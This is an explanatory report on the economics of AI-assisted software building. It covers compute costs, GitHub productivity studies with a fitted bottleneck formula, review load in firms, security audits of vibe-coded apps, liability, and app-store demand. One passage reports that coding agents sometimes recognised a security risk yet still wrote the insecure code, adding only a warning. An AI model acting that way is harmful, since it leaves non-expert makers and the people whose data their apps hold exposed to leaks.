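Running a model costs money even though downloading its weights may be free. DeepSeek V3, one of the systems that Vir and colleagues tested on web apps, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes of memory, while a good laptop has 16 or 32. Running the whole model takes a server with about eight specialised processors. If each rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the server costs $16 to $24 an hour, or roughly $2,600 to $3,800 for 160 hours of work. That is at least 25 times the price of a $100 subscription.

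One person uses only a small part of such a server's capacity, so hosting companies share each server among many customers and charge by the token. Most individuals would use a large open model this way. Smaller open models run on a laptop but are weaker. The cheapest closed models now cost so little, at 2 cents a feature on Luna, that price is no longer a decisive reason to choose an open model for simple work. Broca's switch to Chinese models made sense because Polsia was paying for the requests of thousands of customers rather than for one person's programming.

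Open weights offer more protection against the other barriers. No company can cut a user's allowance, withdraw the model or reject an application, and a builder in a country that Anthropic does not serve can still use an open model. This also weakens the case for holding models back, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. If open models match a restricted one within months, restriction mostly delays wider access, which gives defenders time to repair their systems and approved organisations time to get ahead of everyone else.

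### One person against 2022, and against a well-funded firm

Almost anyone with a computer and an internet connection has gained access to AI tools since 2022. That year, GitHub Copilot cost an individual $10 a month and was of little use to anyone who could not program, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. A person with an idea for an app had to learn to program or pay a programmer, which cost thousands of dollars a month in a rich country. Now the free version of Codex will try to build the app, and a worker in a middle-income country can get much better models for 4% of a month's income. In this sense it is fair to call access "democratised", although people without reliable internet access gain very little.

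Individuals compare less favourably with well-funded firms. In 2022 a rich company could not buy a much better coding assistant than a student could, because no one sold one. Personal plans now range from free to $500 a month, and firms can buy far more usage than that. Individuals and firms can buy Astra or Fable by the token at the same listed price, so the difference is mostly budget. At $2.25 a feature, an individual spending $100 a month on Astra can pay for 44 features, while a firm spending $5,000 a month on each engineer can pay for about 2,200 per engineer.

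In 2022 the firm had programmers and the individual had none, so the gap between them has narrowed for small, simple apps, though it has probably widened for work that benefits from running many agents on the strongest models. But 2,200 features a month is about 110 per working day, far more than one engineer can read carefully. The larger budget helps the firm only to the extent that it has people, or reliable automatic checks, to find out which of those features work.

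## How much of the gain in writing code reaches finished software?

Checking code is one of several steps between writing it and publishing a release, and AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Any gain lost in these steps lowers the share released, the second factor in the income identity.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure how much of the gain reaches finished software. It tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most programmers store and share code. Its data cover autocomplete, *interactive* agents that work while the developer watches, and *autonomous* agents that work alone.

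### Gains at each step

Many people who adopt an AI tool leave a public trace, such as the file with a standard name that Claude Code reads for instructions. For GitHub Copilot, the researchers also had Microsoft's internal subscription and usage records. They paired each adopter with a developer who was active at the same time of year one year earlier, had adopted none of the tools, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks.

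The one-year gap matters because many developers use AI without leaving any sign of it, so an apparent non-user from 2025 may in fact have been using it. The tools were already common by then. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 22–29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Pairing adopters with active developers also matters, because people often start using a new tool at the beginning of a busy period, when they would have written more code anyway.

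The researchers divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's average before adoption, then subtracted the matched developer's change from the adopter's. Autonomous agents had no output before adoption, so the researchers compared the agent's output with the developer's earlier average. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, once the first burst of experimenting had died down. "Projects" means the number of different projects a developer commits code to in a week.

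| Weekly count | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues round the totals to 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals add together estimates for people who took up autocomplete in 2022 and people who took up agents in 2025, and no single group of developers went through all three stages. The release total also leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves.

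How much of the gain reaches releases depends on whether it is measured in commits or projects. Releases per commit fell by about half (1.3 ÷ 2.8 = 0.46), but releases per project fell by only 13% (1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.87). Most of the loss therefore comes before the release stage, because commits grew much more than the number of projects people worked on.

### Who gained

Less active developers gained more in percentage terms but added fewer commits. After adopting interactive agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits, or roughly one extra a week on top of an average of 0.4. The most active quarter made 62% more, or roughly 13 extra a week on top of an average of about 21.

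The headline figures average each person's percentage change, so they describe the gain for a typical developer, not the growth in the total amount of code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises only 11%.

More seriously, the release figures leave out everyone who had no release in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. This left only 2,800 of the about 17,300 people who adopted Claude Code. The figures therefore exclude people who published their first program with an agent's help, though their leverage, measured by finished software, may have changed the most.

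The researchers also required some earlier coding activity and excluded app-building tools such as Replit and Lovable, so the results are about people who already programmed.

### How certain the estimates are

Developers chose when to adopt each tool, so a busy period could explain part of the apparent gain. To estimate how much, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any computer). Commits rose 14% after people subscribed to GitHub Pro, which is within the margin of error, and 23% after they started using Docker. Docker itself may have helped them, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that a busy period could explain. Subtracting it from the 109% gain for interactive agents leaves 86%.

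The same subtraction leaves much less of the gain in releases. Docker users' releases rose 12%, which is more than the 10% gain from autocomplete and over half the 20% gain from interactive agents. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex, perhaps because different kinds of developers chose each tool. The 30% figure is therefore much less certain than the 180% figure, and the true gain in releases could be well below 30%.

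It could also be higher, because releases vary in how much work they contain. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put twice as many improvements into each one. Demirer and colleagues count a project at most once a week, however many versions it publishes, and do not measure what the versions contain. This way of counting may partly explain why releases did not rise at all among the tenth of developers with the most releases before adoption.

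In the best-known experiment on the subject, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the randomised trial between February and June 2025. The developers had expected the tools to make them faster.

That trial is now out of date because it tested the tools of early 2025. METR began a second one in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it produced no clear answer. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI on each. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

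METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made recruitment harder too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had banned AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task took. METR thinks the real speedup was larger than it measured, because the missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most. It is redesigning the study.

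People report larger gains when asked directly. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were so large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they remembered how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

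Results from field studies also conflict. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists findings of large gains that fade after a few months, no effect, and 40% more merged pull requests. Most of this evidence is about single tasks or pull requests, so even a large and certain speedup would not show that people release more software.

### Why the gain shrinks

Economists have a general explanation for why gains can shrink before they reach the final product. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, treats production as a set of tasks in which a serious failure in one can ruin the result. Charles Jones (2011) used the related idea of weak links to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others.

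In 2026 Jones applied the idea to AI. If machines take over tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, and do them instantly and at no cost, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its original level. For tasks that make up 20% of spending, the limit is 1/0.8 = 1.25, a 25% rise, because people still have to do the other 80%.

Demirer and colleagues apply this reasoning to the steps of a single production process. At each step, a developer combines the output of the previous step with more human work. Someone has to decide which commits belong together, for instance, and make them fit the rest of the program before opening a pull request. The gain that reaches the next step is

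G′ = [θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*G* is the factor by which output rose at the previous step, and *G′* is the factor at the next step. A 228% rise at the previous step means G = 3.28. θ measures how heavily a step relies on the work it receives. When θ is 0.75, a 1% rise in incoming work raises the step's output by about 0.75%. σ is the *elasticity of substitution* between incoming work and human effort, or how easily one can replace the other. When σ is 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

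The researchers looked for the values of θ and σ that best reproduced the results for autocomplete. They chose autocomplete because it helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later step must have come through the steps before it. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. For the step from lines to files, the calculation is

3.28^(−3) = 0.028
0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.271
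0.271^(−1/3) = 1.54

Files should therefore rise by 54%. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the gain in commits, and so on up to releases.

The fitted formula also covers the case of free, unlimited code. As *G* grows without bound, G^(−3) approaches zero, and the first step gives 0.25^(−1/3) = 1.59. The table compares both calculations with the measured gains.

| Step | Autocomplete, measured | Formula, starting from +228% | Formula, unlimited code | Interactive agents, measured |
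|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +59% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +9% | +20% |

Going from about three times as much code to an infinite amount adds about a third of a percentage point to releases. Rearranging the formula makes the reason clearer:

1 − G′^ρ = θ(1 − G^ρ)

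With ρ = −3, the quantity 1 − G^(−3) cannot exceed 1, even when code is unlimited. Each of the five steps from lines of code to releases keeps three-quarters of that quantity, so for releases it is at most 0.75^5 ≈ 0.237. G^(−3) is therefore at least 0.763, and *G* is at most 1.094.

The limit on how much AI can raise releases depends on how many steps remain after the one where it helps. If a tool could produce unlimited pull requests, only two steps would remain, and the limit would rise from 9% to 32%. With unlimited projects, it would be 59%. A tool that helps moderately near the end of the process can therefore raise releases more than one that makes writing code instantaneous.

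Agents may do better than the formula allows because they help with more than writing code. Interactive agents can edit many files, summarise changes and point out what a reviewer should look at, and autonomous agents open pull requests by themselves. At every step, the measured gains from interactive agents exceed the limit the formula sets even with unlimited code. For autonomous agents, the measured gain in pull requests is 72%, against a limit of 20%. If later agents also take over testing and publishing, more of the gain should reach users.

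### Problems with the model

The formula holds human effort constant at every step after writing code. In practice, a developer who saves ten hours of typing can spend them reviewing and testing. That could matter a great deal, since in this model releases double if the amount of code and the human effort at every later step both double. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and explain that the full version has no neat solution.

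The fitted values probably reflect some of this shift, because the measured gains include whatever people did with the time they saved. So the 9% limit holds only if people keep dividing their time as Copilot's users did in 2022, which seems unlikely once an agent writes nearly all the code.

The researchers also assume that θ and σ are the same at every step. The formula's largest error is at pull requests, where it gives a 19% gain but the measured gain was 11%. Turning commits into pull requests may be a tighter bottleneck than the later steps.

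I worry more about the starting point, the 228% rise in lines of code for autocomplete, than about either assumption. Lines of code also rose by about 180% after people adopted Docker or GitHub Pro, neither of which writes code, so much of the autocomplete gain may have nothing to do with AI. Files, pull requests and releases rose more with Docker than with autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for commits is better supported, because earlier field experiments with Copilot found a broadly similar gain of 26%. But if autocomplete added less code than it appears to, less of the gain was lost at the first step, and σ should be higher.

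Small changes in σ change the estimate a great deal. If σ is 0.5, the value that gives Jones's formula, and θ is unchanged, unlimited code could raise releases by 31% instead of 9%. A higher σ would also explain some of the agents' advantage without assuming that they help at later steps. These uncertainties affect the 9% figure much more than the general result that a large gain in code becomes a much smaller gain in releases.

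It may not apply to non-specialists, because app builders handle most of the steps between writing code and finished software. The limits would then be non-specialists' own testing and the demand for their apps. Demirer and colleagues found signs that demand is limited, since the number of new apps in the main app stores has multiplied but total use has not increased.

### Review inside companies

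*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses private records from 718 firms rather than data from public GitHub projects, which are unusual workplaces and often run by volunteers. The records cover 300 million events, such as code changes, project tickets and calendar appointments. The paper compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose with both assistants and agents, but the gains did not fully reach software output or employment. For agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

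He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company well placed to gain from AI coding tools. The company makes software for other businesses and put no limit on employees' use of the tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

Developers roughly met the target, with the average rising from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so they did not get there by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from a company-wide rise in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of that was due to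 AI.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain small enough to be chance. Managers' output rose by about 86%, more than that of engineers at any level, probably because many managers had written little code before. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use the tools more.

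Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. The $19 is many times Morph's estimate of what a feature costs at list prices. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a pull request can be larger than the feature Morph priced, and the company probably paid for many attempts it never used.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company responded by having AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, so much of the remaining human review consisted of approving without a written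 comment.

In the model's terms, AI entered the process at the review step, which is why the extra code did not pile up there. It is less clear whether the company lost anything. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and soon after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss a flaw that surfaces a year later, or a program that the staff no longer understands. The study also counted pull requests, not releases, customers or revenue, so the doubling is a gain in the middle of the process.

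Something similar may be happening in science. Codreanu and colleagues (*AI in Science*, September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

### Practice or better models

Demirer et al. and He et al. disagree about whether the gains grow over time because developers get more practice or because the models improve. At the company, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, and most of the later increase was associated with accumulated use. AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any new model came out. On GitHub, the gains of Claude Code's earliest adopters fell and then levelled off during the summer of 2025, and rose sharply when Anthropic released a much better model, Opus 4.5, in November. Copilot's autocomplete ran on an unchanged model in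 2022, and its users' gains did not grow with practice.

Neither comparison is conclusive. By November, Claude Code's earliest adopters also had up to nine months of practice. At the company, only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last new model became available, too few for a precise comparison. The tool's records also did not include which model each developer used.

If better models account for most of the gain, other people and firms can catch up as soon as they can afford the latest one. If most of it comes from practice, each will first need months of learning. The company in He and colleagues' paper took ten months to reach its target, even with no limit on spending.

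## What does software built by non-specialists cost to secure and maintain?

After a program is published, someone has to notice when it breaks or leaks data, repair it and keep its parts up to date. People who make software with an app builder take on these jobs, often without realising it. The costs reduce the income they keep per user, and some fall on other people.

### Access and control

Feng, Damevski and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, distinguish access, the ability to produce code, from control, the ability to inspect, evaluate, maintain and govern it as dependable software. They argue that AI spreads access while control may become more concentrated. People who cannot read code depend on those who can, and both depend on the few companies that own the models and set their prices and safety filters.

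Their argument is partly historical. From the 1950s on, successive tools were supposed to end programming by hand, but each moved the difficulty elsewhere. Their argument also draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that people contribute both code and a mental model of why the program is the way it is. Someone who accepts an AI's code without reading it never forms that model, so they don't have it when the program has to change.

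The evidence comes from one panel discussion at Oregon State University on 17 April 2026. The panellists were academics and a director from the chipmaker Nvidia, and the researchers looked for recurring themes in the transcript. They do not claim that the views are statistically representative. No panellist was there as a non-specialist builder, so the paper is better evidence of what experts worry about than of what happens to such builders.

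A person can control something without understanding it. Most drivers cannot repair an engine, but they can pay a mechanic. Similarly, if an agent can inspect and repair a program for a few cents, the program's owner may not need to read the code. This works only if agents are good at the job and owners know to ask them.

### What audits have found

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, started with 74,800 public GitHub projects that showed traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They kept the 9,041 where AI wrote the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the code. About 11% of these were live on the internet, and they picked 200 live web apps at random.

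The researchers ran four AI security audits on each app, which produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Another agent tested whether the suspected flaws were exploitable, and two of the researchers checked the remaining ones by hand. They counted a flaw only if both agreed that an attacker could use it, which left 1,186.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the typical affected app had six. The researchers rated two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. The most common flaw, found in 64% of apps, was broken access control, meaning the app failed to check whether a person was allowed to see or change something. In 54%, a visitor could enter text that the app would treat as a command.

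These were all open-source projects, and some of their makers were probably professionals using Claude Code. Deng and colleagues also did not audit hand-written apps in the same way, so their study cannot show that human programmers would have done better.

Other scans cover more apps but look only at what a website sends to visitors. Companies with a stake in the results ran most of them. Matt Palmer, who ran the earliest, worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, according to *Bad Vibes Code*. *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) comes from Symbiotic Security, a security vendor. Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, ran the largest with the newspaper Handelsblatt, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026). Palmer's scan covered apps made with Lovable, and the other two covered apps that store their data with Supabase, a hosted database service.

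| Scan | Apps checked | What the scan counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 | Strangers could read private data | 10% |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 | Any flaw | 98% |
| | | A critical flaw | 16% |
| | | Fully readable database tables | 4% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 | Sent database entries without a login | 71% |
| | | Those entries included email addresses | 21% |

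The share of these apps found to be insecure depends mostly on what counts as insecure. About half of the flaws behind Symbiotic Security's 98% figure were low-risk or informational. Many of the database entries behind Crissy Field's 71% figure, such as a shop's list of products, were probably meant to be public. Email addresses are a better sign of a leak, though some may be published contact details. But some exposures were clearly serious, including more than 80,000 profiles from one forum and over 200,000 chat messages. Nearly all of these apps probably have some flaw, and between one in 25 and one in five of those with a database probably expose data they should not.

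Counts of exposed apps are also hard to verify, because an app may contain only invented sample data. In May 2026 the security firm Red Access reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and said about 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several examples. Base44 said it had received no verified example, which Red Access disputed, according to WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*.

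### One flaw from cause to remedy

The flaw Palmer scanned for shows why makers miss such problems. In many Lovable apps, the visitor's browser talks directly to the Supabase database, using a key that is public by design. The only protection for the data is *row-level security*, database rules that set which records each visitor may read or change. If the rules are missing, the app looks and works the same, but a stranger can read all the data.

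On 20 March 2025, Palmer examined Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites, and found that its entire user table was exposed. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable denied the problem on Twitter and then deleted its posts. Palmer's scan later found the same fault in 170 apps.

Lovable later added a security scanner, but Palmer pointed out that it only checked whether a table had any rule, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed. In May the flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that Lovable disputes it because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

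To fix an app, its maker has to add a rule to each table specifying who can see each record. The maker should then try to open the records while logged out and as a different user. An agent can write the rules in minutes, but the maker has to know they are missing and decide who should see what. Ten months after Palmer's discovery, the same omission exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a vibe-coded social network, within three days of its launch, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

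Some leaks come from the platform and are beyond a maker's control. In April 2026 a flaw in Lovable's platform gave outsiders access to source code, chat histories and customer records from thousands of projects, according to the OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026). Lovable denied that this was a data breach.

### Whether agents can do the inspecting

Deng and colleagues assigned a cause to each of the 1,186 flaws in their study. In 55% of cases, the AI had ignored a security rule that the request never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server and not only in the browser. Another 15% came from shortcuts that made a demonstration work, and 9% from adding a protection in one place but not in others. They could link fewer than 1% to an unsafe instruction from the user, though most instructions leave no trace in the code.

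They then repeated 70 of the tasks that had led to a flaw, using newer models (the GPT-5.6 family) and changing one thing at a time. The table gives the share of 210 runs in which the same flaw came back.

| Set-up | Flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request to the mid-range model | 26% |
| Same request, weaker model (Luna) | 40% |
| Same request, stronger model (Sol) | 26% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 24% |
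| Request adds "ready for production" | 11% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 12% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 46% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half and cost nothing. Using a stronger model than the mid-range one made no difference. Detailed technical instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. A non-specialist who pastes in a technical specification they do not understand may therefore end up with a less secure app. The result for Luna also matters for access, because it is the model people on low incomes can most easily afford.

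In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had identified the risk but still wrote the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. A professional might act on the warning, but someone who does not understand it probably won't. Repeated attempts don't guarantee secure code either. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which five rounds of AI refinement increased critical flaws by 37.6%, though with older models.

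Agents do better when experts direct them at widely used software. More than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number of attacks to defend against has also roughly doubled.

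Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, all found by Anthropic's AI: 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Maintainers still have to confirm each flaw, then test and publish a repair, so review is a bottleneck here too.

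AI can also prove that certain flaws are absent. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after repairing bugs in some of them. Verifying one operating system kernel this way took people 20 person-years. Non-specialists benefit without doing anything when their apps use such libraries. But a proof requires an exact statement of what should be true, and a library's developers cannot know, for example, which pupils may see which records in a dance school's app.

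The reply to Feng and colleagues is partly right. Agents can do much of the inspection and repair, but the software's owner still has to ask for it and specify who is allowed to do what.

### How long agent-written code lasts

Maintenance is harder to measure than security. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected about 112,000 GitHub pull requests from June to August 2025, some by people and the rest by five coding agents. For each agent and for people, they took 1,560 commits from accepted pull requests and checked what had happened to the code after three days, one week and three weeks.

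Code written by people lasted longer than code written by agents. At all three points in time, a larger share of human commits still had every added line unchanged, and after three days that share was nearly half. Other developers, or the agents themselves, rewrote and deleted agent code more often, mostly within the first few days.

The differences were small, however. The researchers measured them with Cliff's delta, which compares random pairs of commits from two groups and runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (every commit in one group scores higher than every commit in the other). The gaps between people and agents were 0.05 to 0.14 for survival and 0.04 to 0.29 for rewriting and deletion. Some of the rewriting may have been ordinary improvement, since the study did not separate bug fixes from new features.

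Three weeks is too short to show whether a program becomes expensive to maintain, and the agents of mid-2025 were weaker than today's. Code survival is also a poor measure for non-specialists' apps, because if the maker loses interest, every line remains, including the flaws. The maker may also not realise that the app needs maintenance. Deng and colleagues attributed 6% of flaws to steps the AI had left to the user, such as updating outdated components or keeping secret files out of public view.

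Having a person read all the code is expensive. The median app in Deng and colleagues' collection had 8,254 lines of code and took its maker about eight days to build. At 400 lines an hour, a professional would need about 20 hours to read it once.

### Who bears the cost

If an app leaks data, most of the harm falls on the people whose data it holds. They usually cannot tell how the app was built. Official checks may not help either, because Apple's app review apparently does not examine makers' servers, according to heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps*.

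Employers bear some of the cost too. Red Access found the exposed apps while investigating employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. In November 2026 the security firm Claroc found 35,578 apps made with Grok's app builder that anyone could open without logging in. Many were harmless, but others contained a hospital's staff list and a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care, according to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026).

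The law places much of the responsibility on whoever runs the app. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for protecting it, even if they can't read code. The controller normally has to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and people who suffer harm can claim compensation. When an employee builds a tool for work, the employer is normally the controller. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, such as keeping a private list of friends' birthdays.

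A revised EU directive on defective products covers commercial software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers liable, without proof of fault, for injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not list leaks that expose data without destroying it, so data protection law remains the main route for those claims. In the United States, liability depends more on contracts, state breach-reporting laws, and rules for particular industries such as healthcare.

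These rules give the maker a reason to be careful, but not the skill to judge the risk. Deng and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between responsibility and capability, because the agent does most of the design while the user answers for the result. A solo maker may also have too little money to compensate anyone. Insurance could help, since an insurer can judge risk and pay claims. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that Lovable obtained a safety certificate that includes cover from underwriters at Lloyd's. But the certificate is meant to reassure the purchasing departments of large companies, so it is little help to the customers of a one-person business.

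### When building still pays

Suppose a dance teacher builds a tool that saves her 50 hours a year. If she values her time at $30 an hour, the tool is worth $1,500 a year. Building and maintaining it take 15 hours a year ($450), and the AI subscription costs $240 a year. That leaves $810 a year before counting the cost of any data leak.

Suppose also that the chance of a leak is 2% a year. A leak of her own lesson plans would cost her $500 in wasted time. A leak of other people's data would cost $5,000 for legal advice and repairs, plus $20 for each person affected. These figures are assumptions, because the scans measured how many apps were open but not how often anyone took the data.

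| People whose data the tool holds | Cost of a leak | Expected cost per year | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher | $500 | $10 | $800 |
| 200 pupils | $9,000 | $180 | $630 |
| 2,000 pupils at several schools | $45,000 | $900 | −$90 |
| 10,000 pupils at many schools | $205,000 | $4,100 | −$3,290 |

Building a tool pays as long as the chance of a leak multiplied by its cost is less than $810. If the chance of a leak is 2%, building pays for tools for up to about 1,775 people. At a 10% chance, the limit falls to 155 people, so even the tool for 200 pupils would lose money.

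A professional review that cost $300 a year and halved the chance of a leak would save only $90 a year with 200 pupils. With 2,000 pupils, it would save $450 and make the tool worthwhile again. With 10,000, the review would not be enough to make the tool worthwhile, but a tool used by that many schools would probably earn far more than the value of 50 hours, and that income could pay for better protection.

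The teacher may decide differently, because she may not bear the whole loss. If she bears a tenth of it and the pupils bear the rest, the tool for 10,000 costs her only $410 a year in expected losses. She gains $400 a year by running it, while the pupils lose an expected $3,690.

A private tool for one person is usually worth building even with poor code, provided its owner checks the results. A wrong total can still mislead the owner, as often happens with spreadsheets. The owner also needs to make sure the tool is private, because Axios reported that some app builders made new apps public unless the user changed a setting. Once the tool holds other people's data, the risk grows with each person added, although the tool looks the same to its owner.

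## Do users and gatekeepers keep up with the extra products?

Unlike a private tool, which needs only its maker's approval, a product for strangers has to get past a gatekeeper and then win users' attention. Both gatekeepers and users have limited time. Gatekeepers affect the share of products released, which is the second factor in the income identity, and users determine the third, the number of users per release.

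### Many more apps, few extra downloads

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that developers released about 600,000 new apps in Apple's App Store in 2025, 30% more than in 2024. They released 560,000 in the first half of 2026, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. That was twice as many as in the first half of 2025, but downloads rose by only 2%, as Mendes (2026) reported in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*. If new apps' share of all downloads stayed the same, the average new app got about half as many downloads as a year earlier (1.02 ÷ 2 = 0.51).

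Appfigures found that iPhone app launches rose 80% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Digital Today (2026). A rival firm, Sensor Tower, put the rise at 84%.

Demand had still not caught up by the autumn. Worldwide app downloads rose 0.1% year on year to 37.6 billion in the third quarter, while spending inside apps rose 4.4% to $45 billion, according to *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Sensor Tower's figures. Revenue from generative AI apps doubled, and ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the highest-earning app worldwide, so at least some of the extra spending went to the companies that make AI models rather than to people who build apps with them. Apple's chief financial officer said the App Store's performance that quarter was similar to the prior year's and pointed to weakness in mobile games, according to *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App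 Store performance flat* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026).

The number of new apps is less unusual than the growth rate suggests, because developers released them at a comparable rate in 2016, without AI. *2026 is on pace for more than 1 million new app* (Birchtree, 2026) points out that developers added 1.1 million iPhone apps in 2016, about as many as 2026 is on course for. Sensor Tower's figures imply a lower total for 2016. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that Sensor Tower's annual count fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, so if the 2024 total was about 460,000, the 2016 total was about 890,000.

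### What happens to a new app

Total downloads include those of old apps, so they show little about how new apps do. Demirer and colleagues, who estimated large gains in code but small gains in releases for individual developers, also tracked new apps in several stores. They grouped apps by the month they first appeared and added up each group's use in its first three months. For Apple, they counted ratings because Apple does not publish installs. They excluded apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come preinstalled, and used repeated snapshots of each store to include apps that had since disappeared.

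| Store | New apps a month | Use in first three months, all new apps together | Share with almost no audience, from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 in 2023 to early 2025, about 100,000 by April 2026 | Roughly flat | 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
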